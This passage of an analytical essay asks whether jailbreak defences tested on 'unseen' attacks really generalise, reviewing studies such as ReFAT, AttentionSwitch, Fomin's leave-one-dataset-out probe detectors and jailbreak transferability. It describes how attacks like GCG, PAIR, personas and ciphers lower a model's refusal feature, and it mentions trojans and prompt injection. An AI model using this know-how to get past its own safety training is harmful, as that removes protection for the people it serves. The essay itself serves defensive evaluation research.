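The example also suggests how to repair the inference. Suppose the model read both numbers as separate features, with a weight of 1 on the first, and the evaluator knew that the weight on the second was at most 10. The test would then show a variation of 10. Over all attacks, the first feature could still range over 10 and the second over at most 40, so the evaluator could conclude that the variation is at most √(10² + 40²), or about 41. This limit is high, but it follows from the test and a stated assumption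 about the model. Dai and colleagues prove a general result of this sort for features that are a linear function of the input. Between attacks with size limits such as L2 and L∞, an expansion function exists as long as the features' sensitivity in their most sensitive direction is at most B times their sensitivity in their least sensitive one. In the original example no finite B meets this condition, because the sensitivity to the first number is zero.

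Their appendix contains a tighter bound that comes closer to what people mean by a representative test. It replaces V(h, T) with the largest distance, measured in the model's features, between any target input and its nearest source input. In the example this distance is 2, because the target features run from −1 to 3 and the source feature is always 1. On this measure, a set of test attacks is good if every future attack is close to at least one of them in the model's features, however different the two look to a person.

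### What happened on CIFAR-10

Dai and colleagues turned the theory into a training method, variation regularisation, which adds the source variation to the quantity that training tries to reduce. They tried it on several networks, including a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The training attack was an L2 attack of size 0.5. For each further attack, the classifier had to label a picture correctly under both the training attack and the new one:

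| Attacks the classifier had to withstand | Ordinary adversarial training | With variation regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.49% | 85.21% |
| Training attack | 66.65% | 67.38% |
| Training attack and recolouring | 66.52% | 67.30% |
| Training attack and larger L2 changes | 34.72% | 40.74% |
| Training attack and L∞ changes | 6.44% | 13.43% |
| Training attack and spatial distortion | 0.76% | 34.40% |
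| All of these | 0.33% | 11.77% |

The recolouring row should worry an evaluator. Suppose recolouring had been the held-out attack and spatial distortion, which shifts pixels slightly out of place, had not yet been invented. The ordinary classifier would have passed the held-out test, losing only 0.13 points, and the two classifiers would have looked nearly equal, at 66.52% and 67.30%. Against spatial distortion, however, the regularised classifier labels about a third of the pictures correctly, while the ordinary one labels fewer than one in a hundred correctly. The gap persisted over three training runs, with the ordinary classifier averaging 1.21% under spatial distortion and the regularised one 33.70%.

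A held-out attack can be new to the defence and still provide no information beyond what the training attack provided. The five prompt attacks in the study by Che and colleagues are open to a similar criticism, because they succeeded on much the same models.

Regularisation helped, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 3 points in this case and by about 10 for the same network trained against L∞ attacks. It was also much less effective than training on the attacks themselves. When Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 directly on all the attack types in the table, it withstood all of them on 27.23% of pictures, compared with 11.27% for the regularised classifier. In *Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) cite a wider benchmark on which the best defence against multiple or unforeseen attacks kept 3.30% accuracy under the worst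 attack. They think it unlikely that any single model will withstand all current and future attacks reasonably well, and they urge researchers to work on updating defences quickly once a new attack appears.

### How well the bound predicts

Dai and colleagues warn that their bounds "can be quite loose" and may predict the loss under unforeseen attacks poorly. They also say it is unclear whether expansion functions exist for neural networks, which are not linear. To look for one, they measured the source and target variation of 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18 from 15 training runs, and found that a straight line with a fairly low slope lay above all the points. This is encouraging, though an expansion function has to hold for every model of the type, and versions saved from the same run resemble one another. They also had to run the target attacks to draw the line, which is impossible for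 attacks that do not exist yet.

They then used the fitted lines to predict losses under target attacks. For the ordinary classifier in the table, the predicted loss under an L∞ attack was 18.52 and the measured loss was 2.65. For spatial distortion, the figures were 16.51 and 12.26. Overestimates like these are safe but not very useful. In two of the twelve comparisons, however, the prediction was below the measured loss (1.91 against 1.93, and 1.16 against 1.51), so it was not a true upper bound. This is probably because the inputs to the formula are themselves estimates. For instance, the search algorithm used to find the variation can miss the largest value.

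Another line of theory has a similar restriction. Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, observe that ordinary adversarial training overfits to the attack it uses. Their training attack has no fixed size limit. It incurs a penalty, λ, for each unit of L2 size, and it stops growing when a larger alteration would no longer raise the loss by more than the penalty. At that point, allowing an attacker an alteration larger by Δ raises the highest possible loss by roughly λΔ. This holds only when Δ is small, so the argument covers only new attacks that are about the same size as the old ones. In experiments, their method's average accuracy under unseen attacks was higher than the best comparable method's by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points on a set of larger pictures.

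### From pictures to prompts

In all this work, the source is the attack used in training, whereas a held-out test uses attacks left out of training. The main bound still holds for such a test, because its proof assumes only that T contains S and does not depend on how the model was trained. An evaluator can therefore let S stand for the kinds of attack in the test and T for those plus all future ones. The split between the sample part and the threat-model part also still applies. Running a thousand more suffixes from the same search algorithm gives a better estimate of how well the model resists that algorithm but does not change the threat-model part.

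Tests on prompts need a further term, however. The formal definitions assume that the tester finds the most damaging input in S for each request, and a list of existing jailbreaks usually won't contain it. If M is the risk the test actually measures, then

L_T − M = (L_T − L_S) + (L_S − L̂_S) + (L̂_S − M).

The last bracket is the shortfall of the search, and it can be enormous, as it was in the purple experiment of Kim and colleagues. Their models withstood every unseen suffix in the test, but a fresh search found suffixes that broke them. If S is the set of all suffixes, the successful ones were already in S, so the defence failed without a new kind of attack.

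The L2 and L∞ limits have no counterpart in text, because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between prompts. Counting changed words doesn't capture changes in meaning, since adding "don't" to an instruction can reverse what it means, and a French translation keeps the meaning even though nearly every word is different. Without a distance measure, an evaluator can't say that a future jailbreak lies within twice the range of the tested ones, which is the kind of statement that the theorem for linear features requires.

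Chatbot users can also type whatever they like. Dai and colleagues expect the gap to be large, possibly infinite, when the attacker has no limits. For prompts, the bound then stops being useful. If any text may replace any other, T(x) is the same set for every request, and V(h, T) is the largest difference in features between any two texts. This number has to be large, because a useful model must represent a chemistry question and a poem about the sea quite differently. It could be zero only if the model gave every prompt the same features, and such a model could not answer anything.

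A smaller mismatch is that the bound concerns a loss that changes gradually with the model's output, while an attack success rate counts each attempt as a success or a failure. Two jailbreaks can shift the features by the same small amount, and one may leave the graded result unchanged while the other switches the model from refusing to complying. To apply the bound, an evaluator would have to measure something that changes gradually, such as the probability the model assigns to a harmful answer.

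The requirement behind the expansion function still makes sense for language models. The test attacks must have changed whatever a future jailbreak changes inside the model, by an amount that isn't negligible in comparison. No theorem settles whether real jailbreaks meet this requirement, so it has to be tested through experiments on models' internal features.

An evaluator can make the claim well defined by choosing a narrower set of attacks T, such as every suffix of up to 100 tokens added to a fixed list of requests. This set is finite, and it is clear whether a given attack belongs to it. But a claim about suffixes does not cover a jailbreak spread over several messages.

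## Whether the defence has really not seen the attack

Even a narrow claim about suffixes depends on premise 1, which requires that the test attacks played no part in tuning the defence. Papers usually support that premise by calling the attacks "unseen" or "held-out", but either word can describe an attack that differs from the tuning examples by a few characters, or one that nobody on the team has heard of.

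### Six things an evaluator can hold out

Suppose a team builds a filter to enforce the purple rule. Every tuning example combines a question about flowers, from one public collection, with a suffix from the GCG search algorithm. The team could truthfully report a test on unseen attacks after running any of these:

| What the team holds out | The test | What the filter may still recognise |
|---|---|---|
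| Individual prompts | The same flower questions with new GCG suffixes | The questions, and the look of a GCG suffix |
| Requests | Questions about royal robes with GCG suffixes | The look of a GCG suffix |
| A dataset | Questions and jailbreaks that another team collected | Any technique that both collections contain |
| An attack method | Suffixes from AutoPrompt, another gradient-guided search | Gibberish at the end of a question |
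| An attack family | Long conversations that lead up to a flower question | The flower question |
| Attacks kept secret from the team | A jailbreak that an outside laboratory never published | Whatever it happens to share with public attacks |

The tests get harder roughly from top to bottom, but a team can hold out a whole family of attacks and still reuse the requests behind them. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a detector that needs no jailbreak examples but does need some known-malicious prompts for reference. They suggest using AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, for these prompts, and they also build all their test attacks from it. The requests in the test attacks may therefore not be new to the detector, even though the attack methods are.

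Secrecy also differs from the other five levels because it concerns what the team knows, not how the attack works. The UK AI Security Institute's hidden attack, for example, may have worked much like GCG.

### Holding out models instead of attacks

Some benchmarks test a fixed set of attacks on models that weren't used to develop them. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) took 200 harmful requests from *HarmBench* (2024), a public benchmark for jailbreaks and defences. They disguised the requests with existing attack methods, using four small open models to develop the prompts, and kept the prompts that worked on the most models. Their most effective set of 500 prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on ten other models, compared with 53.1% for a random selection from the same pool.

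This is good evidence that old attacks work on models that had no part in selecting them. But a developer with a finished defence needs to know whether future attacks will work on a fixed model. Attacks that transfer well between ordinary models may also do badly against a defended one. Zhang and colleagues report success rates above 60% for all 13 models in a wider comparison, but a separate analysis gives 7.0% for a Llama 3 model labelled "RR", apparently a version defended by representation rerouting.

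Their method could still help people who test defences, who can use it to generate a fresh set of prompts automatically once developers have had time to tune against the old one. Ten models ranked in much the same order on a new set that shared no prompts with the original, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (identical rankings would give 1).

### How a withheld attack gets in

A team that releases whichever version does best on the test attacks, as in the purple example, can greatly overstate how well its defence works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team has five versions that each let through 20% of attacks, and it tests each on 100 fresh attempts. Chance alone typically moves a score by about 4 percentage points, so the lowest of the five scores, which the team reports, will average about 15% instead of the true 20%.

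The same thing can happen to a whole field without anyone doing anything wrong. If a hundred teams test equally good defences on a benchmark of this size, and their errors are independent, the best published score will average about 10%. Researchers do share benchmarks widely. *AttentionSwitch* and *Jailbreak Distillation*, for example, both drew harmful requests from HarmBench. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends HarmBench for repeated rounds of safety training, because researchers can use it to develop attacks and defences together. But each round makes HarmBench less suitable as a test of unseen attacks.

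The tuning set can also include attacks closely related to the test attack. For example, a team might tune a defence on GCG and hold out GCG-M, which has a different name but extends GCG to find one suffix that works for many requests and models.

Prior exposure to an attack is hardest to check when it comes from the base model's training. Developers train language models on large amounts of web text, which can include published jailbreaks. They may also have trained the model to refuse well-known jailbreaks before another team added its defence, and that team usually can't inspect the earlier training data. *Jailbreak Distillation* gives such contamination as a reason to replace public benchmarks regularly, but does not measure how common the problem is. An evaluator can reduce the risk by using only attacks published after the base model's training ended, and can estimate what the model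 already resists by running the same attacks without the defence.

### Eighteen datasets, left out one at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much the level of holding out matters for one kind of defence, a detector that uses a language model's internal activations to classify incoming prompts as malicious or benign. Fomin assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The prompts included jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, attempts to extract a password, ordinary questions, emails, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email.

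For the ordinary test, Fomin split the prompts into five parts, trained the detector on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. For the stricter test, Fomin trained the detector on every dataset except one and tested it on the missing one. Two datasets shared the same task, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 rounds. Neither test used the same examples for training and testing, but in the ordinary test the detector had seen other prompts from the same source.

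Fomin measured the detector's AUC, the chance that it gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random benign one. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in the ordinary test and 0.912 when Fomin left out whole datasets. The detector therefore ranked about one pair in 250 wrongly in the ordinary test and about one in 11 in the stricter one.

Six of the datasets came with an official test set, which is what many papers mean by "held-out data". On these test sets the AUC was 0.997, slightly better than in the ordinary test. The accuracy for each dataset shows how little that meant:

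| Dataset | Official test set | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (instruction overrides) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different prompts from each source, so small differences may not mean much. But the gap ranges from 1 point to 25, and an evaluator could not have known from the official scores which datasets had the large gaps, since SafeGuard and Jayavibhav both looked safe. The overall gap in AUC was similar for Gemma-3-27B, at 8.0 points, and about twice as large for two small Qwen models, at 15.4 and 16.5. Results for single datasets also varied between models. With InjecAgent left out, a detector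 using Llama's activations caught 98.9% of that dataset's prompt injections, while one using the smallest Qwen model's activations caught none.

Leaving out the dataset matters so much because 11 of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a detector can do well by learning where a prompt came from. If every Enron email in training is harmless, the detector can learn to label anything that looks like an Enron email as harmless. Fomin trained a second classifier to name the source dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

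Fomin looked for such shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many separate features. A feature counted as a shortcut if its weight in the detector fell by more than half when some dataset was left out. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama and 22 of 50 for Gemma. The share depends a good deal on the cutoff, and for Llama it ranged from 14% to 56% under other reasonable choices.

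The conference abstract of *When Benchmarks Lie* presents these shortcuts as a way to understand why detectors fail to generalise. In the later text, Fomin is rightly more cautious and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, because deleting the 14 Llama shortcuts changed the AUC by only a tenth of a point. Other features compensated for the loss.

Another experiment suggests that the information that identifies a dataset partly overlaps with the information that identifies an attack. Fomin removed the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best revealed the source dataset. If these had carried only irrelevant information, accuracy on left-out datasets should have risen. Instead it fell by 1.75 points on average, compared with 0.02 points when Fomin removed random directions. Results varied widely between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on one set of email injections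 and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Seven standard remedies, including this one, failed to close the gap.

A defence tested on a held-out dataset may still have been trained on similar data. When Fomin left AdvBench and HarmBench out of training separately, the detector caught 71.1% of their harmful requests, but when both were left out together, it caught 44.6%. The two datasets produce very similar activations in the model, so training on one had helped the detector catch requests from the other. Leaving out the two jailbreak datasets together instead of separately lowered detection by only one percentage point, from 70.8% to 69.8%.

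Even the stricter test leaks a little information from the left-out datasets. To compare models, Fomin chose which layer of each model to read by its accuracy on those datasets. The choice can matter, because on Llama that accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across five layers. The scores on left-out datasets are therefore probably slightly too high, and the true gaps slightly larger than reported.

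### Training on one attack, or on none

Researchers who propose a defence have to choose which attacks to train on and which to save for the test. *HarmBench* compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and introduced a form of adversarial training called R2D2. R2D2 trains against GCG, and the paper's main claim for it is state-of-the-art robustness against GCG. Testing the trained model on new GCG suffixes holds out only individual prompts, the weakest level in the table above. Results on the benchmark's other attack methods are better evidence of whether the training generalises.

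Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) note in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that adversarial training has trouble with failures unlike the attacks used in training. They disturb the model's internal activations during training, rather than searching for prompts that break it, and train it to behave well anyway, hoping to cover faults that no known prompt triggers. They used the method to defend models against held-out classes of attack and to remove trojans, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger.

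Training this way keeps every prompt attack out of the training data, including those not yet invented, but the test attacks can still influence how the defence is tuned. Someone has to decide where in the model to apply the disturbances and how strong to make them. If a team bases these choices on results from the test attacks, those attacks are no longer held out. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later, targeted version that aims the disturbances at particular harmful behaviours. Its training can exclude every attack but still includes the behaviours that the attacks try to obtain.

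### What fifteen plain requests can teach

*AttentionSwitch* is a recent defence whose developers chose what to hold out more carefully than most. It strengthens or weakens some of the model's attention heads, the components that let it draw on earlier words in a text, without changing the model's weights. The main version trained on only 30 examples, 15 harmful and 15 harmless. The harmful ones were five plain requests, five human-written jailbreaks and five GCG prompts. The test used nine kinds of harmful prompt, six of them absent from training.

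The developers chose their training settings using a separate validation set, which contained ten examples from each of the same three groups. The six other attacks therefore had no part in training or in the choice of settings. The version trained on plain requests alone used the same settings, so human-written jailbreaks and GCG had some influence on it. It rejected 96.44% of harmful prompts, against 96.58% for the main version.

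Those two figures are too close to rank the versions. When the developers repeated the main version's training with three random seeds, its average was 96.74%, which differs from its original figure by more than the gap between the versions. Their automatic grader's labels also differed from a human's on 3.9% of the harmful prompts they checked, which is more than the share of attacks that got through.

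Jailbreak examples can still be useful in training. A version trained only on human-written jailbreaks had the highest average of all, at 98.32%. The main version and the version trained on plain requests each used 15 harmful prompts, so including jailbreaks in the main version meant removing ten plain requests. On the DeepSeek model, the main version rejected only 72.8% of new human-written jailbreaks, although it had trained on five others, while the version trained on plain requests rejected 93.2%.

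A rejection rate of 96% after training on plain requests may mean that the defence generalises well. But the test attacks may have been easy, or the models may already have known how to refuse and needed only a push. The undefended models help to separate these explanations. Averaging the results for the five models gives these rejection rates:

| Test prompts | No defence | Trained on plain requests only |
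|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 90% | 99% |
| PEZ | 82% | 97% |
| UAT | 80% | 97% |
| GBDA | 79% | 98% |
| AutoPrompt | 72% | 97% |
| GCG | 70% | 96% |
| GCG-M | 62% | 96% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 57% | 94% |
| PAIR | 49% | 94% |

Without any defence, the models rejected 71% of the prompts overall. PEZ, UAT and GBDA barely worked as attacks, lowering the rejection rate by only 8 to 11 points compared with plain requests. Five of the six attacks left out of the main version's training use gradients to search for text, as GCG does. Only PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request, works in a clearly different way.

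Easy attacks can't explain the whole result, though. The share of prompts that got through fell from 29% to under 4%, and the improvement was largest on PAIR. The models also still answered 98.5% of harmless prompts, so the defence didn't succeed by refusing everything. Checking harmless prompts is essential because ordinary fine-tuning on the main version's 30 examples produced models that rejected 96.1% of harmful prompts but answered only 24.6% of harmless ones. Those models would have looked about as good as *AttentionSwitch* if they had been judged on unseen attacks alone.

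The developers also reran two of the attacks directly on the defended models, using the version trained on plain requests. Average rejection fell from 96% to 89% for GCG and from 94% to 82% for PAIR. The original scores were therefore partly due to the attacks not being adjusted to the defence, but the defended models still did much better than the undefended ones.

The idea that the models needed only a little extra training fits the way the defence works. The developers trained each model to answer harmful prompts with refusals based on those it already gave. Fifteen examples can't teach a model what counts as harmful, so the defence must rely on distinctions the model learned earlier. It seems to make the model apply them to disguised requests too. Even OpenChat, the weakest of the five, refused 69% of plain harmful requests without the defence. Training on plain requests raised its average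 across all nine kinds of prompt from 43% to 93%.

This is useful generalisation, but it may come mostly from the base model. A good control would train an "uncensored" model, one trained to comply with everything, on the same 15 requests, with refusals supplied by another model. If rejection rose to a similar level, the new training would explain the result. If it rose much less, the original result would mainly reflect the refusal training that Meta, Google and the other developers had already done, possibly on some of the same jailbreaks.

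## Whether different jailbreaks exploit the same weakness

When a defence learns from 15 plain requests and then resists both gibberish suffixes and reworded prompts, those attacks seem to have something in common. Premise 2 requires future attacks to share it. If every jailbreak works by weakening one internal signal that normally stops the purple model from writing the word, a defence that protects this signal should stop them all, and a test with three or four held-out attacks would reveal a good deal about the rest. But if each attack family exploits a separate fault, a test has to cover every fault, including any that nobody has found.

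Che and colleagues found that three principal components summarised most of their results on which models the attacks beat, and inferred that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. Other researchers have looked inside the models to see what the attacks change.

### What four attacks do to one direction

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They built on a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that refusal in several open models depends on a single direction. Researchers can treat a model's activations as a position in space, and a direction in that space can correspond to a concept. To find the refusal direction at each layer, Yu and colleagues compared 500 harmful requests with 500 harmless ones:

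r = average h(harmful request) − average h(harmless request),

where h is the activations at the last token of the request. They call r the refusal feature.

They then applied four attacks to 400 requests from HarmBench. The attacks were GCG, PAIR, a set of human-written templates and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. For the jailbreaks that succeeded, they measured the average shift that each attack caused:

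s = average h(attacked request) − average h(original request).

If attacks work by making a harmful request look harmless, the shift s should point the opposite way from r. For all four attacks in all three models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B), s did point that way, to a degree well beyond chance. But the match was partial. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, is 1 for identical directions, and the charts for Llama and Mistral go up to only about 0.5. At 0.5, three quarters of the shift's squared length lies in other directions. Some of this may reflect irrelevant details, such as the setting of a role-play story, and some may help the jailbreak succeed.

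To test whether the jailbreaks worked by lowering the refusal feature, Yu and colleagues reran the successful ones while holding the feature at its average level for the original requests. Success rates fell dramatically for all four attacks, and the quality of the model's writing did not decline. Holding the feature steady would have had little effect on an attack that didn't change it, so these attacks apparently depend on lowering it.

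The experiment doesn't show how the jailbreaks reduce the refusal feature. A gibberish suffix might disrupt how the model reads the request, while a persona might change what kind of answer fits the conversation, and both could reduce the refusal feature at a later stage of processing. A filter that recognises gibberish acts before that stage, so its success against suffixes would be no evidence of how it handles personas. A shared mechanism lets an evaluator generalise from one attack to another only if the defence protects that mechanism.

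### Training a model to refuse without the signal

Yu and colleagues built a defence called ReFAT that targets this shared weakness. During training, they deleted the refusal feature from the model's activations for a random portion of the harmful requests and trained the model to refuse anyway. They recalculated the feature every four steps because training changes it. They did not have to run any of the four attacks.

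The results for Mistral-7B are the most useful, because all four attacks worked well on it beforehand. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three automatic graders:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% |
| R2D2 (trains against GCG) | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% |
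| CAT (disturbs the numerical form of the prompt) | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 10.1% |
| ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% |

The right comparison for ReFAT is ordinary refusal training, which used the same data without deleting the feature. ReFAT lowered the success rate of GCG by a further 41 points, PAIR and AutoDAN by 22 each, and human-written jailbreaks by 9. This is the expected result if the attacks share a mechanism and the defence protects it.

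Compared with ordinary training, R2D2 lowered GCG's success rate by 35 points but PAIR's by only 4, and human-written jailbreaks did slightly better against it. CAT lowered GCG's success rate by 38 points and didn't lower PAIR's at all. An evaluator who tested only new GCG suffixes would have rated both defences nearly as highly as ReFAT, although PAIR succeeded about twice as often against them as against ReFAT. On the other two models, however, CAT roughly halved PAIR's success rate as well. Whether resistance to one attack implies resistance to another can therefore depend on the model as well as on the attacks and the defence.

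The evidence for ReFAT has two weaknesses. On the original Llama model, AutoDAN and the human-written jailbreaks succeeded less often than the plain requests did (2.1% and 7.1%, against 10.4%), so only the results for GCG and PAIR are very informative for that model. Yu and colleagues also used the four test attacks to identify the mechanism, so these attacks influenced the design of the defence even though they were absent from the training data. An attack from a new family, chosen after ReFAT was finished, would have been a better test.

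Yu and colleagues noticed that the GCG prompts that still beat ReFAT often did so by pushing the model into another language, such as Italian, or into colloquial English. They had calculated the refusal feature from harmless instructions in a very different style, and they suggest using more varied instructions. This is a general problem for premise 2. Once a defence blocks the most common method of attack, the attacks that still work are likely to use other methods, so evidence of a shared weakness in the undefended model may not apply to the defended one.

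### More than one direction

Later studies suggest that refusal involves more than a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, where a cone is a set of directions, any mixture of which strengthens refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of tasks the model can't do. Each kind has its own direction, though the safety-related directions lie closer together. The different kinds seem to combine a shared core with features specific to each.

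Recognising harm and refusing may also be separate. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), models mainly represent harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model's activations still largely mark the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) finds that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and hypothesises that some jailbreaks exploit this gap. If so, a detector that reads the harmfulness signal could catch jailbreaks that only suppress refusal, but this would be poor evidence that it could catch jailbreaks that hide the harm.

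Developers have begun to design defences around this. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) combines random deletion of the refusal direction with training on answers that start out harmful. Without that training, the model resisted GCG less well, which suggests that protecting the refusal direction is not enough to stop even that attack. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises ReFAT for strengthening one existing refusal mechanism, and proposes building several. The developer finds a direction whose deletion stops the model refusing, deletes it, and trains the model to refuse without it, then repeats the process with all the earlier directions deleted.

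A model with several independent refusal mechanisms should be safer than one that depends on a single mechanism, but it may be harder to evaluate. If a model has only one mechanism, any attack that suppresses it represents many others. An attack on a model with several succeeds only if it defeats every mechanism or avoids them all, and today's held-out attacks may include no such attack.

### One attack on many models

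Some jailbreaks devised for one model also work on others, which might seem to support premise 2. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 attacks to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models.

They also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations, then checked how often two models agreed on these neighbours. Among the 380 ordered pairs of models, strong jailbreaks for one model always carried over well to the other when the two were highly similar. They also carried over well between some dissimilar models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the later version presented at ICLR in 2026, reports that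 making two models more similar increased transfer, so similarity seems to be a cause of it.

Transfer studies test whether an attack that succeeds on one model also succeeds on another. Premise 2 is about whether, on the defended model alone, the failure of some attacks predicts the failure of the rest. Either can be true without the other. Suppose every model has the same two unrelated faults, one that personas exploit and one that ciphers exploit. Both attacks would transfer to every model, but fixing the first fault would not fix the second. Or suppose each model has a single fault that no other model shares. No attack would transfer, but fixing one model's fault would stop every attack on that model.

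The study does support the more modest conclusion that, if similar models fail in similar ways, a weakness that evaluators find in one model probably exists in its close relatives and may remain after new safety training. Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers for this reason. But many such classifiers are themselves language models and may share some of these weaknesses, so evaluators would have to check for them.

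Persona jailbreaks transferred far more often than cipher-based ones, which counts against a single mechanism. The researchers suggest that personas exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that weak models can't follow a cipher. The 20 models ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters, and *Jailbroken* (2023) had already reported that some vulnerabilities appear only in sufficiently large models.

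The same paper contains an early example of a defence that covered one kind of attack and missed others. Claude v1.3 appeared to have been trained against harmful role-play, and refused role-play jailbreaks even when the request inside them was harmless. But an attacker who tried all the paper's jailbreaks in turn succeeded on every request.

### Probes that failed on new methods

Experiments with a wider range of attacks have found that the attacks have less in common. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the prompts on five open-weight models. They report 10,800 attempts, although 35 times 300 is 10,500. An automatic grader recorded which prompts succeeded. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations at the last token of a prompt and predict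 whether the jailbreak will work. Half of the examples were successful jailbreaks, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The probes did well on new prompts from familiar methods. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods, left each out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. The last three columns give average accuracy on the left-out methods for three types of probe:

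| Model | Familiar methods | Linear | Transformer | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | at least 70% | 47% | 61% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | over 80% | 62% | 56% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | over 80% | 64% | 62% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | over 80% | 79% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | at least 70% | 41% | 48% | 51% |

The probes carried over well only on Ministral, which had no explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features. Their abstract describes transfer as specific to attack families, but the main experiment held out single methods, so the training data could still include related ones. This makes the failures more striking, and it also means the experiment did not establish that probes transfer well within a family.

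However, the probes may make the attacks look more different than they are. On Qwen, for example, the median method succeeded 10% of the time and the best one more than 60%. A probe could therefore predict success on familiar methods by recognising which method produced the prompt, much as Fomin's detector could recognise a dataset, but that would not help with a new method.

Accuracy is also a poor measure when success is rare. The charts list 300 test prompts for nearly every left-out method, apparently all the prompts that the method produced. On Llama 3.2 3B, no method succeeded more than 14% of the time, so a probe that always predicted failure would have scored at least 86%. A probe with a low score may have predicted too many successes but still ranked the prompts in roughly the right order. The AUC, which depends only on ranking, would have distinguished this from a real failure to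 generalise. Kirch and colleagues say that universal features may exist that their probes couldn't detect.

Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of the refusal-feature study. Both teams studied Gemma-7B. If a jailbreak needed only a low refusal feature, a linear probe should have been able to learn that direction and apply it to new methods, but the probe averaged 47%. The findings are compatible if most jailbreaks lower the feature, but whether they lower it enough depends on other factors, which vary between methods and also affect the attack success rate.

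The features that the probes found affect how the models behave. When Kirch and colleagues used the small neural networks to push activations towards "failed jailbreak", compliance with 100 plain harmful requests fell from 21.0% to 4.8% on average. They did not test this on jailbreaks from left-out methods, so their results leave open whether a defence can generalise where a detector fails.

### New attacks from old parts

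Jailbreaks could also be partly alike, if new ones mostly recombine familiar techniques. FAR.AI's testers build jailbreaks this way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls each technique, such as a persona or a text encoding, a primitive, and a combination of them a composite. It says that its list of primitives is not exhaustive, and it leaves out jailbreaks that adapt as they go.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, built a defence on this idea. They analysed 13 attack methods and extracted 21 "meta-operations", such as replacing words, translating text and nesting one scenario inside another. They trained models to look for these operations in a prompt, work out the underlying request, and refuse it if it was harmful. A second stage of training rewarded the models for identifying operations that weren't on the list.

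The tests used three "seen" attacks, which the listed operations largely cover, and four "unseen" ones. On one benchmark, the unseen attacks succeeded against undefended Qwen2.5-7B 88% to 94% of the time. After the first stage of training, their success rates fell to between 13% and 33%, while those of the two strongest seen attacks fell below 5%. With the full method, the rates were 2% to 6% for unseen attacks and about 1% or less for seen ones. The model also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous than it had before, so it hadn't learned to refuse everything.

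This is a strong result, but two of the four "unseen" attacks resemble operations on the list of 21. FlipAttack reverses text, and the list includes "Reversal". QueryAttack puts the request into a structured query language, and the list includes hiding a request in code or another format. The test is therefore better evidence that a defence can handle old operations in new attacks than that it can handle new operations. SafeDecoding, a rival defence that changes how the model chooses its words, also held the four attacks to between 8% and 11%, so resisting them doesn't require a list of operations.

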